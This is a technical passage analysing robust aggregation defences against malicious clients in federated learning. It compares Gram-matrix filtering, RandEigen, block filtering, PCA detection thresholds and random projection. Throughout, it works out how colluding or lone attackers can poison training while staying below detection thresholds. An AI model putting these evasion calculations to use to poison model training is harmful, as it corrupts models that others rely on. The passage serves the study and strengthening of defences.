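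With 50 clients, the server can get the same information from the Gram matrix, which has 2,500 entries. The server first subtracts the average update from every update and writes the results as the rows of an n × d matrix X. The covariance matrix is XᵀX/n, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. The Gram matrix is XXᵀ, an n × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the centred updates from clients i and j.

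Suppose u is an eigenvector of the Gram matrix with a non-zero eigenvalue λ, so XXᵀu = λu. Multiplying both sides by Xᵀ gives

XᵀX(Xᵀu) = λ(Xᵀu).

So Xᵀu is an eigenvector of XᵀX with the same eigenvalue, and the variance along it is λ/n. The argument also works in reverse, so XXᵀ and XᵀX have the same non-zero eigenvalues. If u has length 1, the squared length of Xᵀu is uᵀXXᵀu = λ. The leading direction is therefore v = Xᵀu/√λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue.

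The filter doesn't need to compute v. The clients' positions along v are Xv = XXᵀu/√λ = √λ·u, so client i's score is λuᵢ². In the five-point example, the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is 42, five times the variance of 8.4. The malicious client's entry in u is 8/√84, so its score is 42 × 64/84 = 32.

Computing all the inner products takes n²d = 1.75 × 10¹³ multiplications, or about half that if the server computes each pair only once. The processor above would finish in less than 0.02 seconds. Reading the 700 GB of updates at 5 GB per second takes much longer, over two minutes.

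The server needs to read the client updates only once for filtering, however many rounds follow. It stores the inner products of the original, uncentred updates in a table. To centre the table, it subtracts from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds back the mean of the whole table. When it removes a client, it deletes that client's row and column and centres what is left. Finding the eigenvectors of a 50-by-50 table takes roughly 125,000 operations, so even ten rounds take very little computation. The server then reads the updates once more to average the ones it kept.

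Power iteration finds the leading direction without forming either matrix. The server starts with a random direction and measures each update's position along it. It then multiplies each centred update by its position, adds the results, and rescales the sum to length 1 to get the next direction. Before rescaling, the sum equals XᵀX times the current direction. Each repetition increases the component along the leading direction relative to all others, so after enough repetitions almost nothing else remains.

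One repetition takes 2·n·d = 7 × 10¹¹ multiplications, so 25 repetitions take as many as the full Gram matrix. If the second-largest variance is 90% of the largest, the unwanted part shrinks by 10% per repetition relative to the leading one, and about 7% of it remains after 25 repetitions. This slow convergence matters less for filtering than it would elsewhere, because a direction with 90% of the maximum variance is almost as suspicious as the leading one. However, the server has to rerun power iteration after each round of removals and reread all the updates in every repetition.

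For 50 clients the Gram matrix is therefore the better choice. With 10,000 phones, computing the Gram matrix would take 7 × 10¹⁷ multiplications, while one repetition of power iteration would take 1.4 × 10¹⁴. Power iteration would need fewer multiplications in total unless it took 5,000 or more repetitions.

### Where the d³ figure comes from

Papers on federated learning often describe filtering as requiring far too much computation for large models. Zhu and colleagues give the number of operations as order εn²d³ in this section's notation, or about 9 × 10³¹ for the running example. Lee and colleagues give order εnd³, and write that all earlier methods with dimension-free bounds take at least order nd² operations.

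These figures apply to a program that builds and decomposes a d-by-d matrix, but filtering doesn't require that matrix when there are far fewer clients than parameters. The deviations of 50 updates from their average add up to zero, so they span at most 49 dimensions, and the covariance matrix has at most 49 nonzero eigenvalues. The server can compute all of these from the Gram matrix. On the order of d³ operations are hard to avoid only if the number of updates is comparable to the number of parameters and the server needs every eigenvector.

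Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, give about n²d operations for approximate methods and d³ for exact ones. But when n is much smaller than d, the Gram matrix gives the leading direction exactly, up to rounding error, in about n²d operations.

Faster methods also existed before most of these papers. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) presents an algorithm that achieves the best possible order of error in time proportional to nd, apart from logarithmic factors, which is close to the time it takes to read the updates. Zhu and colleagues cite this work and note that it could speed up their filters, but they didn't use it in their experiments.

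### Filtering in blocks

Zhu and colleagues instead cut each layer of the model into blocks of 1,000 parameters and ran a separate filter on each block. They trained small image classifiers with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Filtering and No-Regret performed well under every attack they tried, while each established rule they tested failed against at least one.

Filtering each block separately makes the covariance matrices manageable, but it weakens the guarantee by a factor of √B, where B is the number of blocks. The filter can leave an error of order σ√ε in each block, and these errors add up across blocks as single-coordinate errors do across d parameters, so the total can reach σ√(εB).

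A model with seven billion parameters has 7 million blocks of 1,000. The square root of 7 million is about 2,600, so an error of 0.32σ per block becomes about 840σ across the whole model. This is still about 32 times better than checking each parameter separately.

An attacker can exploit the gap by making a small shift in every block. If five of 50 clients shift their updates by s in each block, they add only 0.09s² to each block's variance, which may be too little for any filter to act on. Along the direction that combines all the blocks, the shift is s√B and the added variance is 0.09s²B, or 7 million times as much. A filter applied to the whole update could find this direction, but no single block contains it. Choudhary and colleagues confirmed in experiments that filtering in blocks loses the dimension-free guarantee.

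With only a few dozen clients, the server can avoid this loss even if its memory is limited. An inner product is a sum over parameters, so the server can compute a 50-by-50 table of inner products between clients' updates for each block, add up the tables and run one filter on the total. It holds only 1,000 parameters from each client in memory at a time, and the result is the same as if it had processed the full updates at once.

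### RandEigen

Lee and colleagues presented RandEigen at CCS, a computer security conference, in 2025. It also runs one filter on the whole update, but it approximates the leading direction. It first uses a random projection to reduce each update to a short vector. In the paper's settings, the vector's length is 100 times the natural logarithm of d, or about 2,270 numbers for a 7-billion-parameter model. It then finds the leading direction of the short vectors by power iteration from a random starting direction. The server removes clients based on their positions along this direction and averages the full updates of the others.

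The filter removes an update with probability proportional to its distance from the average along the leading direction, rather than to the squared distance. This makes it more likely to remove honest clients' updates. In the five-point example, the two honest updates with the higher scores would each have a 38% chance of removal, compared with 14% under squared distance.

RandEigen has no preset variance limit. It stops when the largest eigenvalue changes by no more than one part in 100,000 between rounds. It also stops after 2εn rounds, or when only a fraction 1 − 5ε of the updates remains. For 50 clients and ε = 0.1, these limits are ten rounds and 25 updates.

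With so few clients, the convergence check probably seldom stops the filter. Every round removes at least the update furthest out, which will usually change the largest eigenvalue by much more than one part in 100,000. The filter would then continue to the round limit and remove at least twice as many clients as there are attackers. The results in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2025) are consistent with this. About half of the clients RandEigen removed in the paper's main tests were not the intended targets, though the model lost almost no quality.

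The proof covers malicious fractions ε below 1/12, or at most four clients out of 50. The expected bias is at most √20(2/ε + 2) times σ, where σ² is the largest variance of the honest updates along any direction. For four malicious clients this is about 121σ. The authors call the bound near-optimal because it doesn't grow with the number of parameters, but it is more than 400 times σ√ε. It also rises as ε falls, reaching 456σ for a single malicious client. This increase reflects the method of proof rather than a greater danger, since a server can always assume that there are more attackers than there are.

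Dong and colleagues combined a dimension-free bound with a running time close to nd six years before RandEigen, although the RandEigen paper describes its method as the first to do so. The paper adds a simple procedure without a preset limit and tests on neural networks under attack.

Those tests covered ten attacks. Seven targeted federated learning and two targeted ordinary centralised training. The authors adapted the tenth, which was designed for finished models, to work during training. The image classifiers had about 260,000 parameters and were trained with 100 clients. The largest model, a language model called BERT, had about 134 million parameters and was trained with 20 clients.

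In the main federated tests, 20% of the clients were malicious, well above the limit in the proof. RandEigen still countered all the attacks. One targeted attack on a digit classifier succeeded every time under plain averaging, 30% of the time under filtering in blocks and 10% of the time under RandEigen. RandEigen gave similar protection when up to 33% of the clients were malicious, but not beyond that.

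RandEigen was about 15 times faster than filtering in blocks of 1,000 parameters, taking roughly 2.5 seconds per training step on the image classifiers instead of 37. With blocks of more than 8,000 parameters, it was over 300 times faster. However, the slower program decomposed a covariance matrix for every block, a heavy computation that the Gram matrix avoids.

A comparison with the Gram matrix would probably have been less favourable to RandEigen. For 100 clients and 260,000 parameters, computing all the inner products in the Gram matrix takes about 2.6 billion multiplications, while RandEigen's random projection alone takes about 33 billion. In the running example, the projection would take 45 times as many multiplications as the exact Gram matrix. The projection saves work only when there are more clients than numbers in each projected vector, so it suits large populations of phones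 better than federations of 50 organisations.

Without an attack, the two image classifiers were as accurate with RandEigen as with plain averaging, while BERT's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 92.5%.

Lee and colleagues' caveat about attacks that bias each step only slightly applies to every filter described here. Even if a filter limited the bias to σ/3, an attacker could shift the average along a chosen direction in every round by more than twice the honest noise of 0.14σ. Lee and colleagues also mention Drupe, an attack whose poisoned examples produce internal representations statistically indistinguishable from those of clean examples. If an attacker could make malicious updates similarly indistinguishable from honest ones, there would be no excess variance for a filter to detect.

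## When a few dozen clients are enough for principal component analysis

In the running example, the honest noise has variance σ² along every direction. When a server has only 50 honest updates, chance alone makes the variance it measures along their leading direction more than a hundred million times larger. PCA can still find colluding clients, but only if their shared shift is large enough and honest updates are nearly equal in length.

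### The leading direction of pure noise

Suppose all 50 clients are honest and their updates are pure noise. Each update is about 84,000σ long, and any two are almost perpendicular. If we project all 50 updates onto the direction of client 1's update, client 1's projection is 84,000σ and the other 49 are within a few σ of zero. The variance of these 50 projections is (84,000σ)²/50, or about 140 million σ².

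Every other client's direction gives the same result, so all 49 non-zero eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are close to (d/n)σ², or 140 million σ². Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, such eigenvalues stay within a fraction 2√(n/d) of their common value when n is far below d. Here that is 0.017%, or 24,000σ².

Because the noise eigenvalues are nearly equal, an attack can stand out. The earlier 17,000σ attack adds 25 million σ² of variance, less than a fifth of what the noise alone produces, but it raises one eigenvalue to 165 million σ² while the others stay within 24,000 σ² of 140 million σ².

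### The spiked covariance model

The spiked covariance model gives the smallest shift that PCA can detect. In this model, the noise has variance σ² in every direction, and the client updates have extra variance θσ² (the spike) along one unknown direction v. The true covariance matrix is σ²(I + θvvᵀ), where I is the identity matrix.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* that the largest observed eigenvalue separates from the rest only if θ is greater than √(d/n). Below that threshold, it lies where it would for pure noise. Their proof covers complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many samples as variables, and they conjectured the same threshold for real data. *The largest eigenvalues of sample covariance matrices for a spiked population* (2008) reports that later work established the same transition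 for data with fewer samples than variables, as here.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, derived an equivalent threshold for a weak pattern added to a noise matrix. Feldman (2021), in *Spiked Singular Values and Vectors under Extreme Aspect Ratios*, extended the theory to matrices with one dimension far larger than the other. He credits Paul, along with Baik and Silverstein, with finding the limits of the spiked model's leading eigenvalues.

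In the running example, √(d/n) is about 11,800. If five of 50 clients share a shift of length Δ, the variance of the clients' positions along it is 0.1 × 0.9 × Δ² = 0.09Δ². The shift becomes visible when 0.09Δ² exceeds 11,800σ², so Δ must exceed 363σ. A shift of that size lengthens an update by only about 0.001%.

Baik and colleagues wrote that they had no intuitive reason for the critical value, but the Gram matrix helps explain it. The inner product of two honest clients' noise averages zero, with a standard deviation of σ²√d, or about 84,000σ². Two malicious clients with the same 363σ shift have an inner product about 132,000σ² higher. This is only 1.6 standard deviations, so no single pair looks suspicious. But five malicious clients form ten pairs, and the leading eigenvector combines the evidence from all of them.

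The whole table of inner products, the Gram matrix, gives the same threshold. Chance inner products among 50 clients raise its largest eigenvalue to about 2√(nd)·σ² above dσ². By Feldman's formula, malicious clients raise it to (τ² + 1/τ²)√(nd)·σ² above dσ², where τ is the shift divided by 363σ. The two amounts are equal at τ = 1, so a shift larger than 363σ raises the eigenvalue above the level chance produces.

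With the malicious fraction fixed, the threshold is proportional to the fourth root of d/n. Halving the threshold would take 16 times as many clients, or 800. Reducing the model to a thousandth of its size would lower it only to about 65σ. Adding up each client's updates over 100 rounds helps more, because a repeated shift grows 100-fold while independent noise grows tenfold. A shift of 36σ per round would then be enough, although lasting differences between honest clients' data would add up in the same way.

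All these results describe the limit of very many clients, so they are only approximate for 50. Feldman's error term for the clients' scores shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/8), which is still 0.61 at n = 50. Therefore, 363σ is an estimate of where detection starts to work, and the change from undetectable to detectable will be gradual.

### Accurate scores from an inaccurate direction

PCA produces a score for each client and a direction in parameter space. When there are far more parameters than clients, the scores can be accurate while the direction is almost entirely wrong.

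Above the threshold, Feldman gives the cosine of the angle between the clients' true and estimated patterns of scores as √(1 − τ⁻⁴). For a shift of 725σ, twice the threshold, the cosine is 0.97. The five malicious clients then lie about 34,000σ from the average along the estimated direction, and the honest clients lie about 4,000σ from it on the other side. Chance moves each client by only about 3,000σ, so the server can easily separate the two groups.

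Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's formula for the other side of the matrix gives a cosine of only 0.018 between the true and estimated directions, so the estimated direction is 89 degrees away from the one the attacker chose. It comes within 45 degrees only when the shift reaches about 39,000σ. *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (2009) studies PCA with a fixed number of samples and a growing number of variables, and calls the extreme form of this failure "strong inconsistency".

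The estimated direction is a weighted sum of the centred updates, with most of the weight on the malicious clients. Their shared shift contributes about 1,500σ to that sum, and their noise contributes 84,000σ. Along this direction, the malicious clients appear 34,000σ from the average after a shift of only 725σ, because most of that distance comes from the same noise that went into estimating the direction.

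A server can use the scores alone to decide which clients to remove. But if it instead kept all 50 updates and removed the estimated direction from their average, more than 99.9% of the malicious shift would remain.

The estimated direction is more useful in the next round. The new round's noise has a standard deviation of only σ along any direction fixed in advance, while a repeated shift of 725σ moves the malicious clients 13σ along the old estimate. This favours detectors that learn a subspace from past rounds, such as *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), as long as the attacker keeps using the same direction.

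### Honest updates of unequal length

The threshold of 363σ assumes that every client has the same amount of noise. If one honest client's update is 1% longer than the others, its squared length is 2.01% larger, or about 140 million σ², and the leading direction points toward that client. Five colluding clients can replace it only if their shift satisfies 4.5Δ² > 140 million σ², so Δ must exceed about 5,600σ, 15 times the original threshold. If 1% is the standard deviation of the lengths rather than the largest difference, the longest of 50 updates will be about 2.2% above average, and the threshold rises to 8,400σ.

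This agrees with Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's general theorem, in which the threshold depends on how the noise's singular values are distributed. The simple formula applies only when the noise has equal variance everywhere.

The server can fix most of this by rescaling all the updates to the same length before centring them. If a client's whole update is 1% longer, perhaps because it trained with slightly larger steps, rescaling restores the 363σ threshold. If only its noise is larger, because it has less data, rescaling also shrinks its copy of the true update. With a true update of 0.1σ per coordinate, this leaves a small imbalance and a threshold of about 550σ.

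The table compares PCA with the distance checks described earlier, for five colluding clients out of 50.

| Check | Shift per client that goes unnoticed | Resulting shift in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Distances, 1% tolerance | 17,000σ | 1,700σ |
| Distances, all honest clients equally noisy | 1,090σ | 109σ |
| PCA, one honest update 1% longer | 5,600σ | 560σ |
| PCA, equal lengths and equal noise | 363σ | 36σ |

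Even in the best case, 36σ is more than 250 times the honest noise in the average along the attacker's direction.

A lone attacker can do far more damage than five colluders who stay below the threshold if it can estimate the part of the update that honest clients share, perhaps from the model's change in the previous round. The attacker adds a shift of 84,000σ to this estimate in place of the usual noise. The resulting update has a normal length and is nearly at right angles to everyone else's noise, just like an honest one, but it moves the average by 1,700σ. PCA on a single round misses this attack because it detects similarities between clients' updates, and no other client's update contains this shift.

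*Spectral Sentinel* (Mishra, 2025) proposes treating a round as suspicious if its eigenvalues depart from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which it claims honest updates follow even when clients have very different data. The paper offers only a proof sketch, which assumes only that each coordinate's variance has an upper limit, whereas the law requires independent entries with equal variance. In the running example, the law confines the eigenvalues to a band about 0.034% wide, but if the lengths of honest updates varied by 1% either way, the eigenvalues would spread over about 4%. A strict test would therefore raise an alarm with no attacker present. The experimental claims also need caution because the paper gives the largest model as 1.5 billion parameters in one place and 345 million in another.

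### Effective rank and hidden dimension

Real updates needn't have equal noise in all 7 billion directions. Effective rank, the total variance divided by the variance in the leading direction, measures how widely the variation is spread across directions. It equals d if the variance is the same in every direction and 1 if all the variation lies along a single line.

Effective rank also determines whether 50 clients are enough to estimate the true variance. Let n be the number of clients, S² the true variance along the leading direction, and r the effective rank, so that the total variance is rS². A typical honest update lies at a squared distance of about rS² from the average, so it alone contributes about rS²/n to the observed variance along the direction from the average to that update. If r is much larger than n, the largest observed variance is therefore at least about r/n times the true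 maximum.

This affects bounds that papers call dimension-independent. The earlier bound of 121σ for RandEigen with four malicious clients assumed that honest updates have standard deviation σ along the leading direction, but Lee and colleagues define that standard deviation using the observed sample. For 46 honest updates, it is √(d/46)·σ, or about 12,300σ, so the bound becomes about 1.5 million σ, which is 18 times the length of an honest update. Clipping every update to a normal length would guarantee a bias of at most about 8,000σ.

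The bound still depends on the number of parameters, through the variance of honest updates. Much of the 1.5 million also comes from loose constants in the proof, but even the lemma behind spectral filtering gives a weaker result than it first seemed to. With an observed variance of 140 million σ² instead of σ², it limits the bias to 3,900σ rather than σ/3.

The usual way of setting a filter's limit makes the problem worse. If the server measures the leading variance on 50 clean updates and accepts up to 4.5 times that variance, five colluders can each add a shift of 74,000σ. Comparing the largest eigenvalue with the other eigenvalues from the same round would be far more sensitive, provided the server first scaled all updates to the same length.

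PCA does much better when honest updates vary in few directions. In the earlier example, with standard deviation σ along 20 directions and σ/1,000 along the other 7 billion, the effective rank is about 7,000, so the observed leading variance is still at least 140 times too large. However, the small noise raises every eigenvalue by nearly the same amount, 140σ², with differences of only about 0.02σ², so the 20 real directions remain visible. Five colluders outside those directions would produce the largest eigenvalue with a shift of only about 5σ, whereas a distance test with 1% tolerance would accept a shift of about 17σ.

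The server can look for this kind of structure in the Gram matrix it already has. If the 49 non-zero eigenvalues are nearly equal, noise dominates and the true effective rank is far above 49. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, the updates share real structure, though this may come from honest clients whose data fall into groups.

### Measurements on small networks

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient's squared length lay in the directions where the loss curved most. They found these directions from the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives at the current parameters, and used k of them for a task with k classes. The fraction started small and soon rose close to 1 during training. The networks ranged from a fully connected digit classifier with about 90,000 parameters to ResNet-18,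 an image classifier with about 11 million.

The ten-dimensional subspace also stayed much the same after roughly the first 100 training steps, while the next ten directions changed quickly. However, Gur-Ari and colleagues computed each gradient on the entire training set, which removes the noise from small batches or separate clients' data, so their result does not describe the differences between clients that PCA would have to capture. In the running example, even if a true update of 0.1σ per coordinate lay entirely within ten directions, noise would still make up 99% of each client update's squared length.

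*Recycling Model Updates in Federated Learning* (Azam, Hosseinalipour and colleagues, 2022) applied PCA to gradients. The researchers trained four kinds of network, up to the image classifier VGG19, and collected one accumulated gradient per epoch (a full pass through the data). A few components explained 95% to 99% of the variance, and the number needed was often as low as 10% of the number of epochs. Larger models did not consistently need more components.

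These gradients came from successive epochs of ordinary centralised training, so they show how slowly one gradient changes over time. Fifty clients that start from the same model could still differ in 49 unrelated directions. The compression method that Azam and colleagues built on this finding doesn't require clients to share any directions, because each client compares its new gradient with its own earlier one and often sends just a single multiplier.

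### Measurements on language models

Language-model researchers usually look for low-dimensional structure inside each weight matrix. A layer's gradient is a matrix, and it has low rank if a few row or column directions account for most of it. *Subspace Networks* (2025) assumes that these gradients stay within a low-dimensional subspace and reports measurements that support this assumption.

*Geometrically Principled Randomized Optimization for Efficient LLM Training* (2025) reports results that suggest the assumption is too strong. During pre-training of a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, a subspace of rank 256 in each layer held around 40% to 50% of the gradient's energy, or squared length. Even a subspace of rank 1,024, which the paper describes as high for a model of this size, held only 70% to 80%.

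Even if every client's gradient for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix had exactly rank 256 and used the same 256 column directions, it could still vary in 256 × 4,096 coordinates, or about a million. That is 16 times fewer than the full matrix has, and the same reduction in every layer would halve the detection threshold.

*Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* (2026) also compares gradients with curvature, using a toy model and a 120-million-parameter LLaMA model. In the larger model, the leading directions on one side of each gradient matrix covered the Hessian's leading directions well, while those on the other side matched them only partly. Gur-Ari and colleagues asked instead how much of the gradient lies within the directions of greatest curvature. The answers can differ because a gradient can cover all of those directions and still have most of its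 energy elsewhere.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), which studies training language models to reason, compares gradients by the leading subspaces of each layer. According to the paper, comparing whole gradients as single long vectors works less well in large models because noise and the many low-energy directions often dominate the comparison. This is a reason for choosing a method rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with client updates being mostly noise.

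None of these measurements gives the effective rank of the differences between clients' updates in a single round, which the server needs. Even when a gradient changes slowly over time or has low rank within each layer, the effective rank across clients could be 20, where PCA works well, or in the millions.

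## Random projection of updates

A server can shorten updates without knowing whether they vary in few directions or many. It multiplies each update by a random matrix with k rows and d columns, then compares the resulting vectors. The multiplication can reduce each update from 7 billion numbers to a few thousand. It approximately preserves lengths and distances, and the k needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of parameters. RandEigen projects updates this way before finding the leading direction.

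### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss property

Suppose every entry of the matrix is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/k. Multiplying one row by an update x gives a weighted sum of the coordinates of x. This sum is Gaussian with variance ‖x‖²/k, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. For a given length, the variance is the same whether x has two coordinates or 7 billion, even if only one of them is nonzero.

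The short vector contains k such sums. Their squares add up to ‖x‖² on average, with a standard deviation of √(2/k) times ‖x‖², or 2.2% of ‖x‖² for k = 4,096. The same holds for squared distances, because the difference between two short vectors is the projection of the difference between the two updates.

A random matrix has the Johnson–Lindenstrauss property if, for any two vectors, the squared distance after projection is within a factor of 1 ± γ of the original with probability at least 1 − δ. (Papers usually write ε for the distortion γ, but here ε is the malicious fraction.) A Gaussian matrix has this property if k is at least a constant times ln(2/δ)/γ². To cover all 1,225 pairs of clients, the server divides δ by 1,225, which adds only about 7 to the logarithm. *Coresets and Sketches* (2016) gives the general rule that k grows with the logarithm of the number of points. With k = 4,096,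 all 1,225 squared distances will usually be within about 8% of their original values.

Client updates must not depend on the projection matrix. A malicious client that knew the matrix could add a change to its update that projects to exactly zero. With 4,096 rows and 7 billion columns, the matrix has a null space of nearly 7 billion dimensions from which to choose such a change. The server should draw the matrix after the updates arrive, or at least keep it secret until then.

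### Preserving every combination of updates

Accurate distances between client updates are enough for Krum, which returns one client's update. Most other rules return a weighted combination of updates, and their bias is the distance between that combination and the honest average. Infinitely many combinations are possible, so a guarantee for the distances between 1,225 pairs of updates doesn't cover them.

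A subspace embedding preserves the length of every linear combination of a set of vectors at once. *Randomized orthogonalization and Krylov subspace methods* (2025) notes that the theory first covered finite sets of vectors and later the subspaces they span.

The distortion still does not depend on the number of parameters. Fifty updates span at most 50 dimensions, so we can rotate the coordinates until every update is zero outside the first 50, leaving the other 7 billion empty. This rotation does not change the distribution of a Gaussian matrix. Only the first 50 columns of the matrix then affect the projected updates, so the distortion depends only on the projected dimension k and the 50 dimensions of the span.

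In *Sketching as a Tool for Numerical Linear Algebra*, Woodruff (2014) proves the result using a finite set of test vectors, chosen so that every combination of length 1 lies within 1/2 of one of them. For n clients, 9ⁿ test vectors are enough. That is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for 50 clients, but k depends on the natural logarithm of this number, which is only about 110. Any other combination is a sum of scaled test vectors, each at most half as long as the one before, so the errors add up to a small multiple of the error on the test vectors.

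The required k is therefore proportional to n/γ², plus a smaller term that depends on the failure probability. Woodruff adds that no projection drawn independently of the data can reduce k by more than a constant factor.

### Projected aggregation

Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, give an explicit constant. In the notation used here, a subspace embedding for n clients needs

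k ≥ (18/γ²)(n + 2 ln(2/δ)).

For 50 clients, a distortion of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, this is 72 × (50 + 10.6), or about 4,400. Reducing the distortion to 0.1 raises this to about 109,000.

Their method, Projected Dimensionality Reduction (PDR), works as follows:

1. The server receives the full updates and draws a random matrix.
2. It multiplies each update by the matrix to get a short vector.
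3. It runs a robust aggregation rule on the short vectors and records the weight given to each client.
4. It uses those weights to average the full updates.

With Krum, for example, the selected client gets a weight of 1 and every other client gets 0. Step 4 matters because the server can't recover an update's 7 billion numbers from a few thousand projected values, but it only needs those values to compute one weight per client.

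The default k is 4,096, slightly below the 4,400 in the example, so the theorem guarantees only that squared lengths are preserved to within about 52%. For the guarantee to cover all 100 rounds of the experiments with a total failure probability of 1%, the allowed distortion must rise to about 55%. Zuo and colleagues' bound on the squared bias grows by a factor of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), where γ is the distortion. This factor is 3 when γ is 0.5, although they describe the acceleration as almost free.

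The theorem's bound is conservative, though. For a Gaussian matrix with k = 4,096, random-matrix theory gives a largest distortion of about 23% over all combinations of 50 updates. In the default matrix, seven-eighths of the entries are zero. This sparsity raises the typical error for a change in a single coordinate from 2.2% to 4.1% of its squared length, which is still small.

### Results on image classifiers

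Zuo and colleagues trained image classifiers with 50 clients on three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet), with 10% or 30% of the clients malicious. Some attackers sent pure noise or a large negative multiple of the honest updates. Others used the "Little Is Enough" attack, which sends the honest average plus 0.7 standard deviations in every coordinate, or "Fall of Empires", which in this study sent the honest average multiplied by −0.1.

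Projection cut the time for Krum from about 8 seconds to between 0.07 and 0.24 seconds. The saving was smaller for the geometric median, which usually took one to three seconds without projection and 0.1 to 0.4 seconds with it.

With 10% malicious clients, projection mostly had little effect on accuracy. With 30%, Bulyan did clearly worse after projection. On TinyImageNet, its accuracy fell by about 5 to 8 percentage points under three of the attacks. For example, it fell from 45.4% to 37.2% under the attack using large negative multiples when clients' data differed most. Under the fourth attack, Bulyan did not converge with or without projection.

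Bulyan does not fit this method well because its second stage keeps different clients' values for different coordinates, which no single weight per client can reproduce. It also tolerates at most 11 malicious clients out of 50. With 15, the number of values to average would be negative, so the experiment must have used a smaller f or a modified rule. Either problem, rather than distorted distances, may explain the loss of accuracy.

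Projection appeared to help in some tests. With projection, Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 64.4% to 74.6% under the Fall of Empires attack with 30% malicious clients. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the projection filters out adversarial noise, but differences between training runs are a simpler explanation. Their tables list both 70.5% and 68.6% for what appears to be the same configuration of projected Bulyan.

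When a rule failed without projection, it also failed with projection. Krum never converged on TinyImageNet under Fall of Empires, even with 10% malicious clients. With 30%, the geometric median failed on TinyImageNet under two attacks, and a fourth rule, maximum correntropy aggregation, failed on all three datasets under the large negative multiples. This is expected from the theory, since accurate distances don't help a rule that computes the wrong result from them.

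Accuracy showed no clear trend as k varied from 1,024 to 4,096, but the comparison used only the noise attack, in which every coordinate of a malicious update has variance 90. These updates have such large norms that even a much cruder projection would expose them, so the test provides little evidence of how small k can be against a careful attacker.

### Why sampling coordinates is weaker

A simpler way to shorten updates is to keep a random sample of their coordinates. Divide-and-Conquer does this before computing the leading direction. If the server keeps k of the d coordinates and multiplies them by √(d/k), the squared length of an update stays the same on average.

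Suppose an attacker changes one coordinate by 84,000σ, the length of a whole honest update. A sample of 4,096 coordinates out of 7 billion includes that coordinate with a probability of about one in 1.7 million. Nearly every draw misses the change completely, and in the rare draw that includes it, the change looks 1,300 times too large. The average over all draws is right, but the server makes only one. The attacker doesn't need to know which coordinates the server will sample.

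A dense random projection adds a random multiple of the changed coordinate to each of its 4,096 output numbers, so the change keeps roughly its full length. Sampling coordinates works when a change is spread evenly over them, because any sample contains a proportional share of the change.

Real gradients are not always spread evenly across coordinates. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, compared pairs of gradients from ResNet-18, an image classifier. When they sampled a tenth of the coordinates, the average error in the inner product was 1.85 times the product of the two gradients' lengths. Random projections to the same size had errors of about 0.05 to 0.09 on the same scale. Sampling was as accurate as projection on large random matrices, where no coordinate dominates.

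However, sampling distorted the angles by only 3.3 degrees on average, in the same range as the projections. This is probably because the same few large coordinates dominated both gradients, so sampling stretched or shrank both by a similar factor. A defence that compares only angles might therefore suffer less from sampling than one that uses lengths, at least until an attacker exploits it.

### Why medians don't survive projection

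PDR can't speed up the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean. Suppose three clients send (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the projection adds the two coordinates. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), which projects to 0. But the three projected updates are 1, 1 and 0, and their median is 1.

Each projected number mixes all the parameters, so we can no longer tell from it which client was extreme in which coordinate. The coordinate-wise median can also take each of its values from a different client, so a single weight per client wouldn't be enough to reconstruct it.

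### Compared with exact inner products

As with RandEigen, projecting 50 updates takes more arithmetic than computing their exact inner products. The inner products need about 25 multiplications per parameter and client. With k = 4,096 and seven-eighths of the projection matrix's entries zero, projection needs 512 additions per parameter and client, or about 20 times as many operations.

Projection with the subspace guarantee takes more operations than computing exact inner products, however many clients there are. At a distortion of 0.5, the formula makes k at least 72n, so the sparse projection takes at least 9n additions per parameter and client, compared with about n/2 multiplications for exact inner products. Krum uses only pairwise distances, for which k can grow with the logarithm of n, so projection can save work there when there are thousands of clients.

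The reported speed-up must therefore come from something else. The largest network that Zuo and colleagues describe has about 138 million parameters. Computing all the inner products for 50 clients would take 1.8 × 10¹¹ multiplications, which is less than a thousandth of a second of arithmetic at 10¹⁵ multiplications per second. Krum probably took eight seconds because the program processed pairs one at a time. Zuo and colleagues point out that their projection is a single matrix multiplication, which modern processors do in parallel, but computing the Gram matrix is also a single matrix multiplication.

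The server can also use the Gram matrix instead of projection to compute the geometric median. Weiszfeld's algorithm, started from an average of the updates, produces only weighted averages of them, so the server can compute each estimate's distance from every update using only the stored inner products. Lee and colleagues already list the geometric median as taking time nearly proportional to nd. Its weakness is its bias, which projection does not remove.

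Exact inner products also reveal weak attacks much better than projected ones do. A projection's error in an inner product is proportional to the product of the two updates' lengths, even when the inner product is close to zero. Two honest updates each have noise of length 84,000σ, so with k = 4,096 the error is typically 7 billion σ²/64, or about 110 million σ². The exact inner products vary by chance by only about 84,000σ².

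After projection, each client's noise has k coordinates instead of d but the same total length. Applying the spiked covariance model to the projected vectors gives a detection threshold (d/k)^(1/4) times higher than without projection. For k = 4,096, this factor of 36 raises the smallest shift that PCA can detect in five colluding clients from 363σ to about 13,100σ. The clients could then move the average by 1,310σ undetected, instead of 36σ.

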